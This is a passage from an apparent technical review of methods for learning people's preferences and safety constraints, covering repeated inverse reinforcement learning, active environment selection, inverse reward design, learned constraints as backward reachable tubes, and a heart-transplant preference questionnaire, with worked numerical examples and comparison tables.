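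These extra ratings for cornering reduce its standard error from 0.71 to 0.22, while the standard error for following distance rises only from 0.10 to 0.11. The first few ratings in a neglected direction reduce error far more than the last few in a well-measured one. Bian and Tan include the G-optimal share for a different reason, to make sure the learner settles on the right option in the current task. They prove that the chance of a wrong choice falls at the fastest possible exponential rate as the number of measurements grows. So even a learner with one task benefits from some measurements that don't seem relevant to it.

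A manufacturer that expects the mountain job can use the idea behind EPIG to plan for it. If *q* is the chance that the decision will depend on cornering instead of following distance, and the starting uncertainty is the same as before, the split that provides the most information on average assigns 102*q* − 1 of the 100 ratings to cornering. That is 50 ratings if *q* is 50%, nine if it is 10%, two if it is about 3%, and none if it is below 1%. This calculation ignores how much harm a bad choice would do, so a manufacturer worried about crashes on mountain roads should collect more cornering ratings.

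The same gap can appear when options have to meet several separate constraints. Cai and Kandasamy (2025), in *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility*, use drug search as an example. The chosen drug has to pass every safety test, but a candidate can be rejected after failing one test, or for working poorly, without settling whether it is safe. Their algorithm tries to eliminate each option in the easiest way. In a simulation with five options and three constraints, where some options were unsafe and others ineffective, a method that ran every test together needed 2.8 times as many measurements as their algorithm.

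Skipping measurements that wouldn't change the choice leaves an incomplete record. A drug rejected for its side effects may still have an unknown solubility, and one rejected as too weak may never have been judged safe or unsafe. Researchers who later look for a drug for another disease shouldn't read "rejected" as "unsafe" or "not tested further" as "safe".

An agent can also lose track of the gap in its knowledge by recording an unmeasured feature as unimportant. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a robot that learns from a person's demonstrations how to carry a mug of coffee. The person takes care to avoid a laptop but pays little attention to how close the mug gets to people. The robot detects this, discards its poor estimate for that feature, and asks the person to compare movements that differ in it. It also explains what it is unsure about. In simulations,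 starting from the corrected estimates improved on standard methods by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, the correction and the explanations each improved what the robot learned.

The robot treats features differently when it judges them irrelevant. With the help of a language model, it decides that the distance to an apple on the table probably doesn't matter, so it starts by assuming that this feature's weight is close to zero. This lets it ask fewer questions when the task is carrying coffee. But if it keeps that assumption when it later carries a bottle of cleaning fluid, it may not avoid the apple. It would be safer for the robot to record the weight as unknown, as the robot with the switch did with box b3.

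### Constraints and penalties in changed scenes

Lindner and colleagues also used their driving simulator to study what happens when the car's task or the road changes. They represented the same driving rules either as a constraint or as a penalty subtracted from the car's reward for each violation. With a penalty, the car can break a rule if it gains enough reward by doing so.

In the first scene, the car had to keep to its target speed. In the second, it had to pull over to the right. In the third, it had the same goal as in the first, but three vehicles blocked the road. A penalty that worked in the first scene was too strong in the second, where the car failed to pull over, and too weak in the third, where the car tried to drive between the vehicles. The car with a constraint pulled over in the second scene and stopped in the third.

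The researchers then tried a range of penalty sizes. Each scene needed a different size, and even the smallest penalty that kept the car within the limit left it with a lower reward than the constraint did. This happens because a penalty sets how much extra reward makes breaking a rule worthwhile. When the goal or the road changes, breaking a rule may gain more or less than before, so the old penalty no longer fits, whereas a limit has no such trade-off to adjust.

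This is good evidence for storing rules as constraints, but it doesn't show that a learned constraint carries over to another scene. The researchers used the true constraint in all three scenes, with weights such as 0.8 for getting too close to another car and 0.3 for leaving the street. They tested learning separately in each scene and never reused in one scene an estimate that ACOL had learned in another.

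An estimate from the first scene might fail in the third. On an open road, a program gains little by leaving the street, so ACOL could find the best program with only a rough estimate of that weight. Once vehicles block the road, driving round them on the verge may be the fastest option, and the choice depends on that same weight. A car using the rough estimate could leave the street when it should have stopped, because its constraint would have the right form but the wrong numbers, as in the mountain job.

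ACOL's guarantee covers only the options and goal it started with, and it assumes that the constraint is a weighted sum of the features. If that assumption is wrong, measurements concentrated around one decision can give a biased estimate of the constraint for other decisions. Lindner and colleagues (2021) acknowledge a similar limit for IDRL, which might not be the best way to learn a reward that generalises to other environments. They suggest choosing questions for a distribution of environments instead. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) takes a step in that direction by asking people about imagined changes to the environment.

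## Learning constraints that hold in later tasks

An agent that uses ACOL may need new measurements for each new job, even if it works for the same person for years. It could instead learn the person's constraints once, accurately enough to reuse them. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) worked out what this requires when the agent learns by watching the person. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers what somebody values from what they do. In the repeated version, the program observes the same person across a series of tasks.

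In their model, the person's reward in each task is a sum:

$$Y=\theta_\star+R$$

The agent knows *R*, the reward for the task itself, but not *θ*⋆, the concerns the person brings to every task, such as staying healthy, avoiding debt and obeying the law. Amin and colleagues give the example of a car that earns *R* for parallel parking. It may park perfectly and still box in the neighbouring cars, because courtesy to other drivers is part of *θ*⋆ rather than *R*.

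### What one task leaves open

Suppose a driver drops a passenger at the station every morning. She can stop in a side street or at a bus stop nearer the door. Let the side street count as 0, and let *b* be the value she puts on stopping at the bus stop, apart from any convenience. It can be anything from −1 to 1. The shorter walk from the bus stop is worth 0.3 on the same scale, but she always uses the side street. A car that watches her can conclude that *b* + 0.3 is at most 0, so *b* lies between −1 and −0.3. (The figures are invented.)

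On a morning of heavy rain, the shorter walk is worth 0.6. She would now use the bus stop if *b* is −0.4, but not if it is −0.9. The car couldn't have learned which value is correct from even a thousand dry mornings, because each gives the same inequality.

Infinitely many versions of *θ*⋆ fit what a person does in any single task, so her standing concerns cannot be identified from one task, but they can be identified from a series of different tasks. Amin and colleagues prove that two versions of *θ*⋆ lead to the same behaviour in every possible task only if they differ by the same constant in every state. The person collects this constant whatever she does, so it does not affect her choices, which is why the side street could count as 0. Any other difference between two versions can be detected in some task. For example, if a task reward exactly cancelled one version, a person with those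 values would be indifferent between all her options, while a person with the other values would still have a preference.

This model treats every concern as a penalty, like the penalties that failed in Lindner and colleagues' driving tests when the scene changed. Because no entry in *θ*⋆ is larger than 1, the model can't represent a driver who would never block a fire lane, whatever the weather, unless the designers keep the task rewards small.

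### Choosing the tasks or taking them as they come

If the car could arrange the driver's tasks, it could find *b* by binary search. It would first make the two stops equally convenient and see which she chose. If she chose the side street, it would make the bus stop more convenient by 0.5, then by 0.25 or 0.75 depending on her choice, and so on. Each demonstration halves the range of possible values, so after seven the car could estimate *b* to within 0.01. To reach an accuracy of *ε*, it would need on the order of log(1/*ε*) demonstrations.

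This number stays the same whether there is one place to learn about or a thousand. In the environment that Amin and colleagues construct for the proof, the person can either stay where she is or move to the reference place, and one demonstration reveals her choice at every place. The agent can therefore run all the searches at once. But a driver who had to show her choice at each of the thousand places separately would need a thousand times as long.

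Most agents can't choose their tasks in this way. In the second version of the problem, the tasks arrive in any order, and the proof allows for an adversary who picks them. The agent proposes a policy for each task. A policy that is worse than the person's own by more than *ε* counts as a mistake, and she then demonstrates what she would have done.

The agent keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in *d* dimensions, that contains every value of *θ*⋆ still in play. Here *d* is the number of features the person's concerns depend on. The agent acts as if the centre of the ellipsoid, *c*, were the truth. Let *x* describe how much the agent's proposed policy has of each feature, and let *x*⋆ describe the person's. After a mistake, the agent has learned that *x*⋆ is better than *x* by more than *ε* under the true values. Under *c* it was no better, or the agent would have proposed it. Subtracting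 one statement from the other gives

$$(\theta_\star-c)^{\top}(x_\star-x)>\varepsilon$$

So *θ*⋆ lies on a known side of a plane through the ellipsoid's centre. The agent discards the half on the other side and draws the smallest ellipsoid that contains the remaining half. Each mistake multiplies the volume by at most *e*^(−1/(2(*d*+1))), which is a reduction of at least 4% with ten features.

The volume can't go on shrinking for ever. Every candidate the agent discards differs from *θ*⋆ by more than *ε*/2 in at least one feature, so a small region around the truth always survives. Comparing the volume at the start with the volume of that region limits the number of mistakes, *M*:

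$$M\le 2d(d+1)\,\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}$$

The limit on mistakes is on the order of *d*² log(*d*/*ε*). With *ε* = 0.1, it is about 1,065 for ten features and over 4,300 for twenty.

A better algorithm might make fewer mistakes, but Amin and colleagues also prove that in the worst case every algorithm makes on the order of *d* log(1/*ε*). Their adversary tests one feature at a time and sets the task reward so that, given everything the agent has learned, either choice is equally likely to be right. The agent is therefore wrong about half the time. After one pass through all *d* features, the agent has made about *d*/2 mistakes and the range for each feature has halved. The adversary then starts again. With ten features and *ε* = 0.1, this comes to roughly 17 mistakes.

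### Who pays for a mistake

A limit of a thousand mistakes is reassuring only if the person can survive each one. In the version above, she examines the proposed policy before the agent acts, so a mistake takes her time to check the policy and demonstrate a better one. Amin and colleagues also analyse a more realistic version in which the agent acts and the person steps in when she sees it take a bad action, then shows it what to do from the state where it went wrong. Because a single run gives noisier evidence than a full policy, the limit on mistakes rises by a factor of about 1/*ε*², or 100 when *ε* is 0.1.

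This version fails in the case of the office agent on the shared drive. If the agent deletes the only copy of a folder under a legal hold, the manager can't demonstrate anything useful from that point on, and she may not even notice the deletion. Amin and colleagues say that a bad policy arguably shouldn't count as a mistake if the person fails to realise it is bad. That may be fair for matters of taste, but deleting the folder does serious harm even if nobody notices until a lawyer asks for it.

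The limit also doesn't determine when the mistakes will happen. An agent that gets similar tasks for a year may make none, but it will learn almost nothing about *θ*⋆. It can then make a mistake on the next unfamiliar task, so a clean record in one job is weak evidence about how it will do in the next. The agent has learned *θ*⋆ to within *ε* only when no conceivable task could lead it into another mistake, and it can't ensure that it reaches this point if somebody else chooses the tasks.

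The ellipsoid stays long in the directions that no task has tested, so it records what the agent hasn't learned. The algorithm ignores this when it acts and uses only the ellipsoid's centre. A more cautious agent could check whether the same policy is best for every point in the ellipsoid and, if not, ask the human before acting.

More recent work on a closely related problem limits the total loss instead of the number of mistakes. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a junior doctor who recommends a treatment for each patient and then sees which one the senior doctor chooses. The senior doctor weighs *d* attributes of each treatment but never explains the weights. The paper gives a method whose total loss stays below 13√*d*, however many patients arrive. No method can do better than √*d* in the worst case. *Tight Regret Bound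 for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) had reached the same dependence on *d* a month earlier, but with a constant of about two million and no proof that the method runs in a practical time.

With ten attributes, the total shortfall is at most about 41, so fewer than 411 recommendations can fall short by more than 0.1. Tiny errors may continue indefinitely, as Sakaue says of his own bound. This scale differs from that of Amin and colleagues, so the 411 and the 1,065 are not directly comparable. A total is a sensible measure if many small losses are as bad as one large one. The worst possible recommendation falls short by 2 on this scale, so the bound alone would allow twenty of them. A hospital would also want to know the worst case for each patient.

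### Constraints shared across tasks

Other researchers have tried to learn the shared constraint itself, without turning it into a reward. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) posed the problem of finding one constraint that holds across a person's tasks, such as that a car must avoid the scene of an accident wherever it is going. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the example of a kitchen robot that shouldn't break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table.

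Like the methods in Liu and colleagues' survey, Kim and colleagues' method infers a constraint from behaviour that would have earned a high reward but that the expert avoided. Learning from one task typically produces a constraint that forbids too much, because the method can rule out everything the expert didn't happen to do. A robot that has only watched the expert make sandwiches might conclude that the dishwasher is off limits. When it sees the expert clear the table, it can drop that constraint and keep the one about plates. In simulated control tasks, Kim and colleagues found that they could learn tighter constraints from a variety of tasks.

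The two approaches lead to different mistakes when there is too little data. An agent with an overly broad constraint leaves the dishwasher alone and annoys its owner, while one that acts on the centre of a large ellipsoid may do something she would have stopped.

### Choosing where to watch

An agent can often influence what it observes. A robotics laboratory can easily change an object's weight or a surface's friction, but every demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. The laboratory therefore has to choose which environments to use for demonstrations when the goal stays the same and only the surroundings differ.

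Observing an expert in two environments can be enough to learn what she wants, if the environments differ in the right way. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of two that don't. An expert prefers one of two places, such as rooms. Her actions have no effect on where she ends up in the first environment and only a slight effect in the second, so she acts almost at random in both. A learner could conclude that she prefers the other room, since this explains her behaviour nearly as well. In a third environment, where actions do decide the room, a learner that had drawn this conclusion would tend to leave the room she prefers.

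Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that what an agent learns from an expert in two sufficiently different environments carries over to any other environment with the same states and actions. What it learns in only one environment carries over only to similar ones. Their proofs assume that the expert usually picks better actions but has some chance of picking any action, so her behaviour shows how strong her preferences are as well as which option she likes best.

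Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, present a method for choosing the environments one at a time. For each environment *P*, it calculates a matrix *H_P* that measures how much the expert's best behaviour there depends on each part of what she values. If her behaviour in *P* doesn't depend on some part at all, no number of demonstrations in *P* will reveal it. Adding these matrices over the *k* demonstrations so far gives *H_k*, the information the agent already has. The potential gain from another demonstration in *P* is

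$$g_k(P)=\bigl\|H_k^{\dagger/2}\,H_P\,H_k^{\dagger/2}\bigr\|_2$$

This number is large when behaviour in *P* depends heavily on something the agent has little information about. The agent first collects demonstrations from each environment in turn. After enough of this initial data, the loss from using the learned reward in *P* is at most *g_k(P)* times a factor that is the same for every environment. The agent therefore asks for its next demonstration in the environment where *g_k(P)* is largest.

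The worst loss across the available environments is guaranteed to fall roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of demonstrations. The rate doesn't depend on the number of environments, though a larger set may require a longer warm-up. Taking turns throughout has a weaker guarantee, because most of the demonstrations may repeat what others have already shown.

Villin and colleagues tested the method on sets of 100 random mazes in which a simulated expert walked to goals of different value. Without a warm-up, the active method did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking turns did with 100, but the proof relies on the warm-up. With a warm-up of a third of the budget, the method caught up after about 60 demonstrations. They had to guess the length of the warm-up because the theoretical length depends on the values the agent is trying to learn.

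The method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. In these mazes the expert moves at random, which shows the agent that she has no preference among the squares she can reach. An agent that learned only from successful attempts would miss this.

In a separate test, the agent had ten small artificial environments to choose from and received 100 demonstrations. Villin and colleagues then measured its worst loss across 1,000 environments it had never seen.

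| How the agent chose environments | Worst loss, ten evenly varied environments | Worst loss, ten unevenly varied environments |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice with warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Taking turns | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| One environment only | 18.2 | 24.4 |

(Losses are multiplied by 100.) Choosing well among the ten environments helped most when they differed unevenly. Even so, the lowest loss with the uneven set was about four times the loss from taking turns through the even set.

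The theory explains this by splitting the loss in an unseen environment into two parts. One shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other is a bias that no number of further demonstrations will reduce, because it comes from values that affect behaviour in the new environment but not in the available ones. For example, if none of the streets where a car can watch its driver has a fire lane, the car can't learn from her driving how much she minds blocking one unless it gets a wider choice of streets.

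The tests used small environments with at most 49 states, and the method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. It must also compute a separate policy for every environment with demonstrations, which would be slow for thousands of environments.

### Forty questions about heart transplants

A questionnaire can describe situations that nobody could arrange as a task. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) used one in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* to learn how people want the United States to allocate donor hearts. In earlier studies of organ allocation, people were often asked which of two patients should come first. Zilberstein and colleagues instead asked people to compare the yearly results of two whole systems, for instance one with fewer deaths on the waiting list and another with more transplants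 for patients from poor areas.

Each system had scores on six measures. The method assumes that a person's overall rating is a weighted sum of these scores and estimates the weights. Like the ellipsoid algorithm, it keeps the set of all weights that fit the answers so far and cuts this set with each new answer. It constructs two systems that get equal ratings under the central estimate, so that either answer removes a good part of the set. A wrong guess does no harm, since no patient's treatment depends on it. If the estimate isn't accurate enough after up to 30 such questions, a second phase compares and eliminates candidates from a fine grid. This phase has a proven limit on the expected number of questions.

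The 26 people who finished answered about 40 questions each on average, with a range from 17 to 74. Each question has three possible answers (one system, the other, or too close to call), so *Q* questions can distinguish at most 3^*Q* sets of weights. With *d* measures and an accuracy of *ε*, the number of noticeably different sets grows like (1/*ε*)^(*d*−1). For six measures and the study's accuracy of 0.05, the minimum is therefore about 14 questions, ignoring a constant. The real questionnaire took about three times as many, but far fewer than choosing questions at random, which failed to reach the target within 250 questions in simulations.

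Another 22 participants gave up before finishing the forty questions, after eight on average. An agent that tried to learn someone's weights for every part of life this way would need a lot of patience from them.

Everyone who finished then answered ten more questions as a test. The learned weights matched the person's answer exactly 76% of the time, and 91% when the researchers allowed for near ties. On average, people gave the most weight to the years of life gained from each heart (0.37) and to survival on the waiting list (0.28), and the least to the distance a heart has to travel (0.04).

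Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the weights and trained an allocation policy to score well under the averaged weights. In a simulation based on real records from April to December 2019, they compared this policy and the current American one with an ideal policy that knew in advance which hearts and patients would arrive. The current policy achieved 66% of the ideal score, and the new policy achieved 95%.

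Much of that improvement didn't require the questionnaire. A simple policy that gives each heart to the patient with the most years to gain scored 0.92 without using anybody's weights. The new policy did better mainly because it gave more transplants to disadvantaged patients. The score also reflects the weights of only 26 people. The researchers recruited them from academic communities, and 14 had doctorates. Patients or surgeons might give different weights.

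### Why the weights can be reused

Zilberstein and colleagues chose to learn weights because the options for allocating hearts change with the supply of donors, the patients and medical practice. They point out that a small regret for one set of options generally doesn't carry over to another, whereas an accurate estimate of the weights does.

Take two measures, years of life gained and survival on the waiting list, with weights *w* and 1 − *w*. (The scores are invented.)

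| Policy | Years gained | Waiting-list survival |
|---|---|---|
| A, available today | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B, available today | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C, available next year | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| D, available next year | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Policy A is better than B whatever *w* is, so an agent that uses minimax regret has zero regret today if it chooses A, and it stops without asking anything. Next year the choice is between C and D instead. Their values differ by 1.2*w* − 0.6, so an agent that knows nothing about *w* could lose up to 0.6. An agent that had learned *w* to within 0.05 could choose the wrong policy only if *w* was within 0.05 of 0.5, and would lose at most 0.06.

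The two approaches meet if the regret covers every possible option. Let *u* be the person's true weights and *û* the estimate, both scaled to length 1, and let the options be all profiles of length 1 with no negative scores. The best option for the person is then *u* itself, with a value of 1, and an agent that relies on its estimate picks *û*. Its regret is

$$1-\hat u^{\top}u=\tfrac12\,\lVert\hat u-u\rVert^2$$

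This regret is small exactly when the estimate is accurate. An agent therefore has to learn the weights to keep regret low in every task it could meet, so task-directed learning becomes exhaustive learning.

An accurate estimate can be reused only while the same measures matter. If a new treatment raised a question about children's access to hearts, the six weights wouldn't cover it. A weighted sum also can't represent a strict limit, such as a minimum survival rate that no gain elsewhere can offset. The researchers looked for more complicated preferences by giving language models 13 participants' written explanations. The best of these models predicted 79% of the test answers, against 82% for the weighted sum. With ten answers from each person, the difference is only four answers out of 130. This result gives no reason to abandon weighted sums for these questions, but it is weak evidence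 about strict limits, which the study wasn't designed to find.

### Preferences without a simple form

Exhaustive learning is far harder without the assumption of a weighted sum. Zilberstein and colleagues assume only that a person never considers a higher score on any measure worse. They look at options that score equally well on exactly half of the *d* measures and zero on the rest. None of these options is at least as good as another on every measure, so a person could find any combination of them acceptable, and the agent can't infer her opinion of one from her opinions of the others.

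There are 20 such options with six measures, 184,756 with 20, and about 138 billion with 40. Learning which of them one person accepts would take a separate yes-or-no answer for each. The paper proves that even the narrower task of finding the best option for two such people together requires information that grows exponentially with the number of measures. The proof shows that anyone who could find that option could also tell whether two people's private lists share an item, and earlier research had established how much communication that takes.

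The result applies to learning preferences exactly in the worst case. Real people's preferences have more pattern than that, and an approximate answer may be good enough. But exhaustive learning is practical only if the agent's designers assume some pattern, and its guarantee then depends on that assumption being true. A task-directed learner with few options doesn't need the assumption, because it can find a person's favourite among five options with four comparisons, however strange her preferences are.

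The methods differ in what they learn, what they cost and where their guarantees hold:

| Method | What it learns | Cost | Where the guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amin and colleagues, agent chooses the tasks | Standing concerns to within *ε* | On the order of log(1/*ε*) demonstrations, each covering every state | Any task with the same states |
| Amin and colleagues, tasks arrive in any order | Enough to limit mistakes, though some concerns may stay unknown | At most on the order of *d*² log(*d*/*ε*) mistakes | Any series of tasks, if somebody catches and survives each mistake |
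| Gupta and colleagues | A working estimate of an expert's weights | Total shortfall below 13√*d* | Any series of options with the same attributes |
| Villin and colleagues | The values that the available environments can reveal | Loss falls roughly as 1/*n* after a warm-up | The available environments; a bias can remain elsewhere |
| Zilberstein and colleagues, weighted sums | A person's weights on a fixed list of measures | About 40 questions for six measures | Any options with scores on the same measures, if the answers fit a weighted sum |
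| Zilberstein and colleagues, unrestricted preferences | The best option for two people together | Information exponential in *d* in the worst case | No affordable method exists for the worst case |

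## How learning for one task fails when conditions change

A person's behavior in one task is consistent with many different sets of values, so an agent that has watched only that task may be wrong about the next. An agent that learned everything accurately for its original conditions can also fail if it meets something new, controls a different machine, relies on a model that fits only the cases it asked about, or becomes better at its job.

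### Terrain the designer didn't plan for

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target across lawns and dirt paths. She writes a reward that favours short routes and discourages driving on grass. It has no term for lava, because she doesn't expect any. When the robot encounters lava, its terrain detector gives a meaningless reading, so the reward takes an arbitrary value and the robot may drive into the lava.

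Alice specified only the preferences that could change the robot's behaviour on a lawn, much as a task-directed learner would learn only those preferences. The robot wrongly assumes that she doesn't care about anything she left out.

Inverse reward design treats the reward she wrote as evidence about what she wants. The robot assumes that she tends to write rewards that lead to behaviour she likes in the environment she had in mind. Let *w̃* be the weights she wrote, *w* a candidate for the weights she really wants, and *φ̃* the amount of each terrain the robot would cross in that environment if it followed *w̃*. Then

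$$P(w\mid\tilde w)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp(\beta\,w^{\top}\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

where *β* reflects how good she is at writing rewards, and *Z(w)* adds up the same exponential for every reward she could have written. Her map had no lava, so the lava weight multiplies zero everywhere in the fraction. The robot therefore learns something about grass but ends with exactly the beliefs about lava it started with.

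Suppose, using invented figures, that each step subtracts 1 from the reward, the direct route takes six steps and crosses one lava square, and a detour takes ten steps. The robot assigns equal probability to a lava square being worth 10 or −10 to Alice. The average is zero, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the direct route, which has an expected reward of −6, compared with −10 for the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning with the average ignores this uncertainty. Their robot instead compares the worst cases, −16 for the direct route and −10 for the detour, and takes the detour.

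The robot can detect this kind of gap before it moves. If several rewards fit Alice's map equally well but assign different values to a square ahead, the robot can't tell from her reward how to value that square.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on small maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 5% lava. A robot that followed the exact written reward often crossed the lava, and the method reduced this. It helped even when the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw sensor readings for each square. It also helped when two sensors that had always agreed began to disagree, with one classifying lava as the target and the other classifying it as grass. The robot then went to a target that both sensors classified as one.

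Every method did much worse when the robot first had to classify each square as dirt, grass or target, because it could easily label at least one lava square as a target. The robot then couldn't be uncertain about how that square differed from a real target, because its classifier had given both the same label.

The cautious robot also avoids good surprises, so it would take the same detour around a pot of gold it had never seen before. The researchers expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would solve this, and the invented example supports them. Asking Alice about lava would raise the cautious robot's score by 7 on average, because half the time her answer would let it take the direct route, which scores 4, instead of the detour, which scores −10.

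Later work kept the basic idea. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, and the robot combines these rewards as evidence of what the designers want. This took the designers less work and led to better performance. The method would help with a car whose designers had thought only of clear weather, provided somebody included a wet road among the environments. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the true reward need not be among those the designer could have written, so a designer whose options had no term for lava may still want the robot to avoid it. The lava experiments used grid maps and rewards that were weighted sums of features, so they are better evidence of why the failure happens than of how often it would happen in current agents.

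### Constraints that belong to one vehicle

Suppose a robot watches a driver cross a forest many times without hitting a tree, and uses a method like that of Kim and colleagues to infer what she avoids. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that the robot learns something larger than the locations of the trees.

A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop. If it is 20 metres from a tree and has no room to swerve, it hasn't hit the tree yet, but it will. A careful driver never gets into that position, so the robot sees her avoid it as consistently as she avoids the tree.

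The failure set is the set of states in which the failure has already happened. The backward reachable tube includes those states and every other state from which the driver cannot avoid failure if disturbances such as wind are as bad as they can be.

The first part of the proof compares a driver who tries to avoid only the failure set with one who tries to avoid the whole tube. The first driver never enters the tube, because every path from there ends in failure. The second also avoids the failure set, because the failure set lies inside the tube. The two drivers therefore have the same best policies, so no one can tell from a demonstration which set a driver is trying to avoid.

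The second part works out which set the learning method returns. The method compares how often an unconstrained learner visits a state *s* with how often the expert does:

$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}$$

The proof assumes some randomness in both policies, so that the learner visits every state and the expert visits every state outside the tube. The ratio is then infinite inside the tube and finite everywhere else. Watching more tasks with the same vehicle doesn't help the learner distinguish the tree from the braking distance around it, because the expert never enters the tube in any of them. Varied tasks can still teach Kim and colleagues' kitchen robot that the dishwasher isn't off limits.

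Qadri and colleagues checked this with two simulated cars and a round obstacle. Both cars moved forward at a speed of 0.6 by default, and a disturbance could push them at up to 0.6. The agile car could change its speed by 1.5, enough to reverse against the strongest push. The other could change its speed by only 0.7, too little to stop it when the disturbance pushed it forward at full strength. After about 200 navigation tasks with each car, the learned constraints resembled the true tubes, which the researchers had calculated separately.

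For the agile car, the tube nearly matched the obstacle. Someone who tested only that car would conclude that the method had found the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues note that earlier studies commonly used agile systems.

The difference matters when another vehicle uses the constraint. A lorry that can brake at only 4 m/s² needs 50 metres to stop from the same speed. A car that learned from lorry drivers would therefore keep 50 metres away when 25 would do. It would be safe but slow, and on a narrow track it might find no permitted route at all.

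A lorry that learned from car drivers would treat 40 metres as acceptable. If it plans ahead with an accurate model of its own brakes, it will still brake in time, because it must stay out of the car's tube later. If it checks only whether its current state is forbidden, it will brake at 25 metres and hit the tree at about 14 metres per second.

The office agent could make a similar mistake if it learns from an administrator who deletes doubtful folders freely because she can restore any file for thirty days. If the agent applies the same constraint to a drive with no backups, it will delete folders that nobody can restore.

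Designers can check for this problem by relearning the constraint on a second vehicle, or by testing whether the constraint's boundary shifts when the vehicle's speed changes. The trees don't move, so a boundary that shifts must depend partly on the vehicle.

Qadri and colleagues suggest two remedies for future work. One is to learn constraints from features that don't depend on how the vehicle moves. If the only feature is the gap between the vehicle and the nearest tree, a driver who sometimes creeps close past a tree shows that small gaps are allowed. The new vehicle must then work out its own braking distance and be able to match the expert's behaviour on those features.

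The other remedy is to learn a constraint on each of several vehicles and forbid only the states that all of them forbid. Every tube contains the failure set, so their overlap does too, but the overlap leaves out states from which only some vehicles could not avoid failure. If one vehicle is better than the rest in every way, the overlap is that vehicle's tube. Designers would get more from vehicles with different strengths, such as one that brakes well and another that turns well.

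### Rules about order in new places

Good features may not be enough if the agent can't express the rule. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) studies rules that depend on the order of events. In one simulated task, an agent must always avoid red areas and must avoid blue ones until it has reached a green one. The method searches for a logical formula that all the demonstrations satisfy and the learner's attempts break. It then trains the learner to obey that formula and repeats the process.

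The researchers tested the learned formulas in settings the demonstrations hadn't covered. These included larger spaces with different coloured areas, wavy surfaces for a wiping robot, and more steeply tilted holes for a robot that inserts a peg. The holes were tilted by at most 10 degrees in the demonstrations and by 45 and 90 degrees in the tests.

In the new places, the five rival methods broke the true rule in more than 85.9% of runs, except with a wiping robot that often got stuck at the start. That robot's low rate is therefore weak evidence that it had learned the rule. Cho and colleagues' method did best on every task but still broke the rule in 63.3% of runs with the peg. The count is strict, because a single moment of lost contact makes the whole run a violation.

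Part of the problem was that the robots didn't fully obey the rules they had learned, because the training method let them trade some compliance for reward. Cho and colleagues took an example formula from each task and looked only at runs that obeyed it. Those runs broke the true rule 7.8% of the time on average, and 11.2% of the time with the peg. Designers can use the same check to decide whether to fix the rule or the policy. The rule is wrong if people object to a run that obeys it, and the policy needs more work if the run breaks the learned rule.

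All the methods received the same constraint-related features, but the rival constraint learners did badly because they evaluated each moment separately and couldn't represent "not until". The new method's formulas came close to the true ones. For example, it learned a minimum distance from red areas of 0.205, when the true value was 0.2. A real robot arm also inserted a peg into holes tilted at −25, 60 and 90 degrees, after up to four hours of further training for each. These results support storing a rule in a form that fits it. They don't test Qadri and colleagues' remedy, because the simulated tests changed the robot's surroundings but not its abilities.

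### Informative questions and a wrong model

When the car manufacturer split its ratings 98 to 2, it knew too little about cornering. It could collect more ratings, but they may not help if its model has the wrong mathematical form.

Suppose it wants to predict discomfort from cornering speed, measured from 0 to 1, and assumes that the relationship is a straight line. The most informative plan is to collect half the ratings at speed 0 and half at speed 1, because the two ends determine the slope of a line best. In fact, discomfort rises with the square of speed. The fitted line is *y* = *x*, which is right at both ends but predicts 0.5 at half speed, where the true value is 0.25. (The example is invented and leaves out random noise.)

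| Where the ratings come from | Fitted line | Average squared error over all speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Half at each end | *y* = *x* | 6/180 |
| Spread evenly | *y* = *x* − 1/6 | 1/180 |

The informative plan leaves six times as much error. More ratings at the ends won't reduce this error, and they won't reveal it because the line fits them perfectly. Here the error makes the manufacturer too cautious about medium speeds. If discomfort rose steeply at first and then levelled off, the same plan would make medium speeds seem more comfortable than they are. Adding a share of G-optimal ratings, as in Bian and Tan's method, wouldn't help, because the G-optimal plan for a straight line also uses only the two ends.

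In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) simulated 1,000 experiments of 100 measurements each, in which the true relationship was a quadratic curve. When the learner's model allowed for a curve, choosing informative measurements reduced the error faster than choosing at random, though both methods ended with the same error. When the learner assumed a straight line, informative measurements led to worse predictions than random ones. The bias from choosing measurements this way tended to be larger the further the model was from the truth.

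In these linear models, the best next measurement depends on the model and its assumed noise but not on the answers so far. The manufacturer would therefore keep testing the two ends no matter what its passengers reported.

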